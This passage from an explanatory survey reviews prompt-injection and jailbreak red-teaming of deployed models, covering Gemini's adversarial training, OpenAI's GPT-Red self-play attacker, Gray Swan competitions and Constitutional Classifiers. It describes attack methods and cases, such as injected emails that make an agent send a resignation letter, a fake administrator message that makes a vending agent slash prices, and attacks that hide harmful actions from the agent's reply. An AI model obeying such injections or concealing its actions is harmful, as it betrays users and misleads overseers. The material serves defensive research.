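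Repeated attempts also give a grader more chances to count a failed attack as a success. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests unchanged succeeded for 100% of them according to a check for refusal phrases, 50% according to a stricter grader, and 42% according to an informal manual review.

These forecasts are for an attacker who does not learn from failed attempts. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in a test that an attacker model that could revise its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. A forecast based on independent attempts can therefore be too low for a more capable attacker. Attackers can also use a lot of compute to train a model beforehand. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

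A forecast of attack success is not an attack result, because nobody has yet found the inputs it predicts. If an attack has broken 40 of 100 requests, the upper bound on robustness is 60%. A forecast that the attack will break 70 after 1,000 attempts doesn't lower that bound to 30% until someone makes the attempts and checks the replies. A forecast is also not a certificate, because it covers only one way of generating inputs rather than every input in $S(x)$. Even if the forecast is zero, there could still be a single sentence that breaks every request.

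Developers can still use forecasts to decide how many attempts to allow. In the example with $\alpha = 0.3$, the formula gives a success rate of about 26% after 50 attempts and 70% after 1,000. Closing accounts after 50 attempts would prevent most of that increase, unless the attacker can open 20 accounts and so make 1,000 attempts in total.

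## Deployed models: production training and public competitions

Companies that sell language models are better placed than outsiders to attack them, because they have the weights, can read the models' full reasoning, and can afford to train an attacker for a long time. Since 2025, Google and OpenAI have described how they use such attacks to train their deployed models. The companies measured most of the results themselves, so the best check comes from public competitions, in which hundreds of outsiders attack models from many companies.

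### Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked its Gemini models and then trained them on the attacks. In the main test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a tool that passes on private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see that conversation, so the same injected text has to work in many conversations.

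Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks on Gemini. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that make the desired tool call more probable. In the Actor-Critic attack, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the same probability. The third attack adapts TAP, which originally used a grader to score how close each reply came to a jailbreak. Because an injection either triggers the desired tool call or doesn't, the researchers instead measured how many edits would turn Gemini's output into that call, so that the search could favor injections that came close.

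Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of these attacks succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations involving many tools and ran the three attacks on them. They then used another model to generate many thousands more injections from the successful ones. To get a correct response to each injection, they added a warning after the untrusted text, told the model not to reveal private information, and kept only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and with further reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for attacks run afresh on each model.

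| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP still succeeded almost every time on the calendar. As with R2D2, training helped more against odd token sequences than against readable text.

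The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training, because the two models differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it easier to attack in ordinary language. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests.

They also tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, but they acknowledge that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. However, attacks adapted to a defence aren't always stronger than the originals. When they tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, the adapted attack did worse in 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, perhaps because the defence made the search for injections harder without removing the weakness. Testers therefore need to run both the original and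 the adapted attacks.

One of those defences, the same warning placed after the untrusted text, protected the model more than the training did in the one scenario where both can be compared. With the warning, TAP succeeded on the calendar task in 10.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, the warning can stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works less well against multi-step attacks.

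Google reports that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of usefulness in Gemini, whereas many experiments on smaller open models did find a loss. The version tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. The attacks were one part of Gemini's general training data, which may have limited any loss of usefulness.

### Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on the user's behalf. Before the attacker settles on an injection, it can send drafts to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns its full reasoning and actions. This gives the internal attacker more to learn from than outsiders have, because they never see the agent's reasoning.

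In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks aimed at a single tool call or a fixed phrase.

OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

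### GPT-Red's training loop

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and the defenders at the same time, a method called self-play. They cite the re-test by Nasr and colleagues as evidence that models trained on a limited collection of attacks remain open to adaptive ones. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Each round of training has five steps:

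1. A program chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result. The goal might be to make the defender upload private data.
2. The attacker drafts an injection and tries it on the defender. It sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probabilities of the tokens that the defender produced. The attacker can revise the draft many times before submitting it.
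3. Automatic checks decide whether the submitted attack stays within the rules.
4. The defender encounters the attack in the middle of its task and carries on.
5. Both models receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates their weights.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, which includes web browsing, email, programming and operating a computer from screenshots. When OpenAI adds new kinds of tasks to that training, it can turn them into attack scenarios too.

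Let $V$ be 1 if the attack is valid, $G$ be 1 if it achieves the attacker's goal, and $T$ be 1 if the defender completes the user's task. Each is 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the rewards for indirect injection are

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = V\,G, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1-G)\,T .$$

A defender that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious blocks the attack but receives no reward, which discourages over-refusal. In Mądry and colleagues' training objective, by contrast, the attack raises a single loss and the training lowers it.

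For direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, a program usually checks whether the defender broke a rule. The attacker's and defender's rewards are then often exact opposites. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

### Validity checks

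An attacker rewarded only for success could learn to cheat, such as by changing how the defender's search tool works, which no outsider could do. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to edit only one tool response or a few unimportant files. Programs and language models also check the format and length of some attacks. An invalid attack earns no reward, even if the defender would have obeyed it.

Jailbreaks need two further checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the user learns nothing new from the reply. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

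Some attacks still exploit the grading. In one task, the rules banned emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program treated the Chinese characters as banned symbols, so it marked an ordinary answer as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguous rules like this one. Training on such cases may teach the defender about the grader's mistakes, and counting them makes the defender look less robust than it is.

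### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Perez and colleagues had seen the same mode collapse in their attacker.

Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on one defender and 10% of the time on each of eight others. An attacker that faces only the first defender can always use this attack and succeed 90% of the time. If it faces all nine equally often, always using this attack succeeds only 19% of the time. To do better, it has to test how each defender reacts and choose a suitable attack.

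Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. Attackers trained without updating the defenders did worse on unfamiliar models and were more likely to repeat the same attacks, so the defenders also need to keep learning.

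Another experiment compared three ways to train a smaller model in the GPT-5 series: against a fixed attacker model, against a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and through self-play. Self-play produced the most robust defender on direct injections not used in training. During self-play, the attack success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found a new one.

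The re-tests left open whether a language model's developers need to keep searching for new attacks during training. This experiment is the best evidence so far, and it suggests that they do and that the attacker should learn as well. But it covers only direct injections, and OpenAI designed both the training and the test.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, the production model, somewhat differently. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the attacker finished training before it generated injections for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker trained against older models, the newest being GPT-5.5. This is closer to training on a very large and varied collection of injections than to the loop that produced GPT-Red.

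OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way. The paper dates this from GPT-5.2 and the announcement from GPT-5.3.

### GPT-Red against people

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The human results alone would have put an upper bound of 87% on GPT-5.1's robustness in these scenarios, and GPT-Red's results lowered that bound to 16%.

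The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in skill. GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test its attacks. The announcement describes the figures as shares of scenarios, but the paper calls them average attack success rates, so it is unclear how repeated attempts count. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

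GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. One of GPT-Red's messages contained false information that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

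### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different results, depending on where the attacks came from.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in new environments | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% |
| Recreated competition scenarios | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 | Under 4% |
| Injections that imitate the model's reasoning | An earlier trained attacker | 4.1% |
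| Attacks and domains kept out of training | Mostly attacks that had worked on earlier models | 11% to just under 50% |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People, attacking older models | 0% |

The lowest rate for GPT-Red, 0.05%, is one success in 2,000 attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed.

The fourth row corresponds to the robustness OpenAI reports across several test sets, which ranges from just over 50% to 89%. For one of these sets, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each domain, and all agentic programming tasks, out of training. Even at 89% robustness, the attack success rate is more than 200 times the 0.05% in the first row. Choosing strong attacks accounts for some of the difference, but quoting only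 the first row would give a misleading picture of the model.

The 0% for human attacks is weaker evidence because it comes from a static set of attacks that competitors wrote for other models. Gemini 2.5 also did much better against old injections than against new ones.

OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-5.6, with GPT-Red, an attacker it had used to help train that model. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during a test, but Wallace and colleagues report no test in which they retrained it against GPT-5.6. An attacker trained that way, or one built by someone else, might do much better. However, they ran the recreated competition without the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers may find those products harder to break.

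GPT-Red had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks for forbidden content, so its results on prompt injection don't show how well GPT-5.6 resists these kinds of attack. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the company checked for over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online platform where people win money for attacking AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition the company held in spring 2025. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run the competition, and several AI companies supported it.

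More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, about 3.4%, and every model failed at least once in each category of attack. The Decoder gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must be based on some other count. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

The competition in late 2025, whose scenarios OpenAI later recreated, focused on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email as read and give the user a normal-looking summary of the inbox. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

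The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers hadn't run out of ideas when the competition ended.

This result is some evidence against the effectiveness of the adversarial training that Google used to develop the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had the highest attack success rate of any model even without the computer-use scenarios. Those scenarios were its weakest area, with an attack success rate of 16.2%, and the published tests of the training covered only email and calendar tools. The competition did not include a version of Gemini 2.5 without the training, so the model might have done even worse without it.

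Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because competitors could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But a stronger attacker with the same information can raise the rates, as GPT-Red apparently did on GPT-5.1.

Attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. They published 95 attacks on Qwen that transferred to no closed model in their tests. A developer who tested one of those closed models with this set would measure a success rate of zero and learn almost nothing about the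 model's robustness.

One person's group of 63 nearly identical attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel and worked across 21 scenarios and 9 models. The most successful strategy overall was to imitate the model's own reasoning. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found, but The Decoder had already listed simulated reasoning among the common strategies in the spring 2025 competition. People therefore had the basic idea first, though GPT-Red may have developed more elaborate versions.

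The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped design the analysis. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests have to keep changing as attackers adapt. Gray Swan has since run new rounds of the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August.

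### Later models and the independence of the tests

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, says that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and slightly higher for Anthropic's models. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%.

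Google's models therefore went from the weakest in the late 2025 competition to the strongest in this test. The two tests count successes differently and use different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The figures also can't show how much of it came from adversarial training.

Gray Swan isn't fully independent of the companies it tests. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Forbes article *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the late 2025 study. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. The government institutes received the full competition data, so they can check the results.

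### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic defends against jailbreaks by training filters instead of the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output filter predicts after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and can stop the reply partway through.

A written set of rules, the constitution, lists what the filters should allow, such as explanations of school chemistry, and what they should block, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals. Language models write examples for each rule. Sharma and colleagues then translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, and ask another model to invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Training the filters on these automated attacks is a form of adversarial training,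 though the model that invents the attacks isn't trained to defeat the filters.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The aim was to find a universal jailbreak, a method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400).

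No submission got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six answers with a similar level of detail. Attackers did get some harmful information, so the filters didn't stop every jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon. That is a reasonable threat model for this danger, but it doesn't cover harms that need only one answer.

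One submission seemed to succeed completely because a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged a reply. Even a perfect certificate for the filter would not have covered that error.

The early version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. These blocking rates come from automated tests, whereas the thousands of hours of human attacks were against the earlier, stricter version. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had succeeded against classifiers of this kind.

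### Certificates for production models

Neither Google's report on Gemini nor OpenAI's accounts of Atlas and GPT-Red contain a robustness certificate for a production model. Shi and colleagues say that formal worst-case guarantees are so far limited to small models in toy settings. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging" and expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

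The existing certificates for text would help these products very little. Even the strongest detector that Chen and colleagues certified on ordinary requests had an average radius of about two changed tokens, while an attacker can write hundreds of tokens in an email. Shi and colleagues instead recommend combining adversarial training with protections such as CaMeL. CaMeL alone wouldn't be enough because it can't stop an injection from falsifying a summary.
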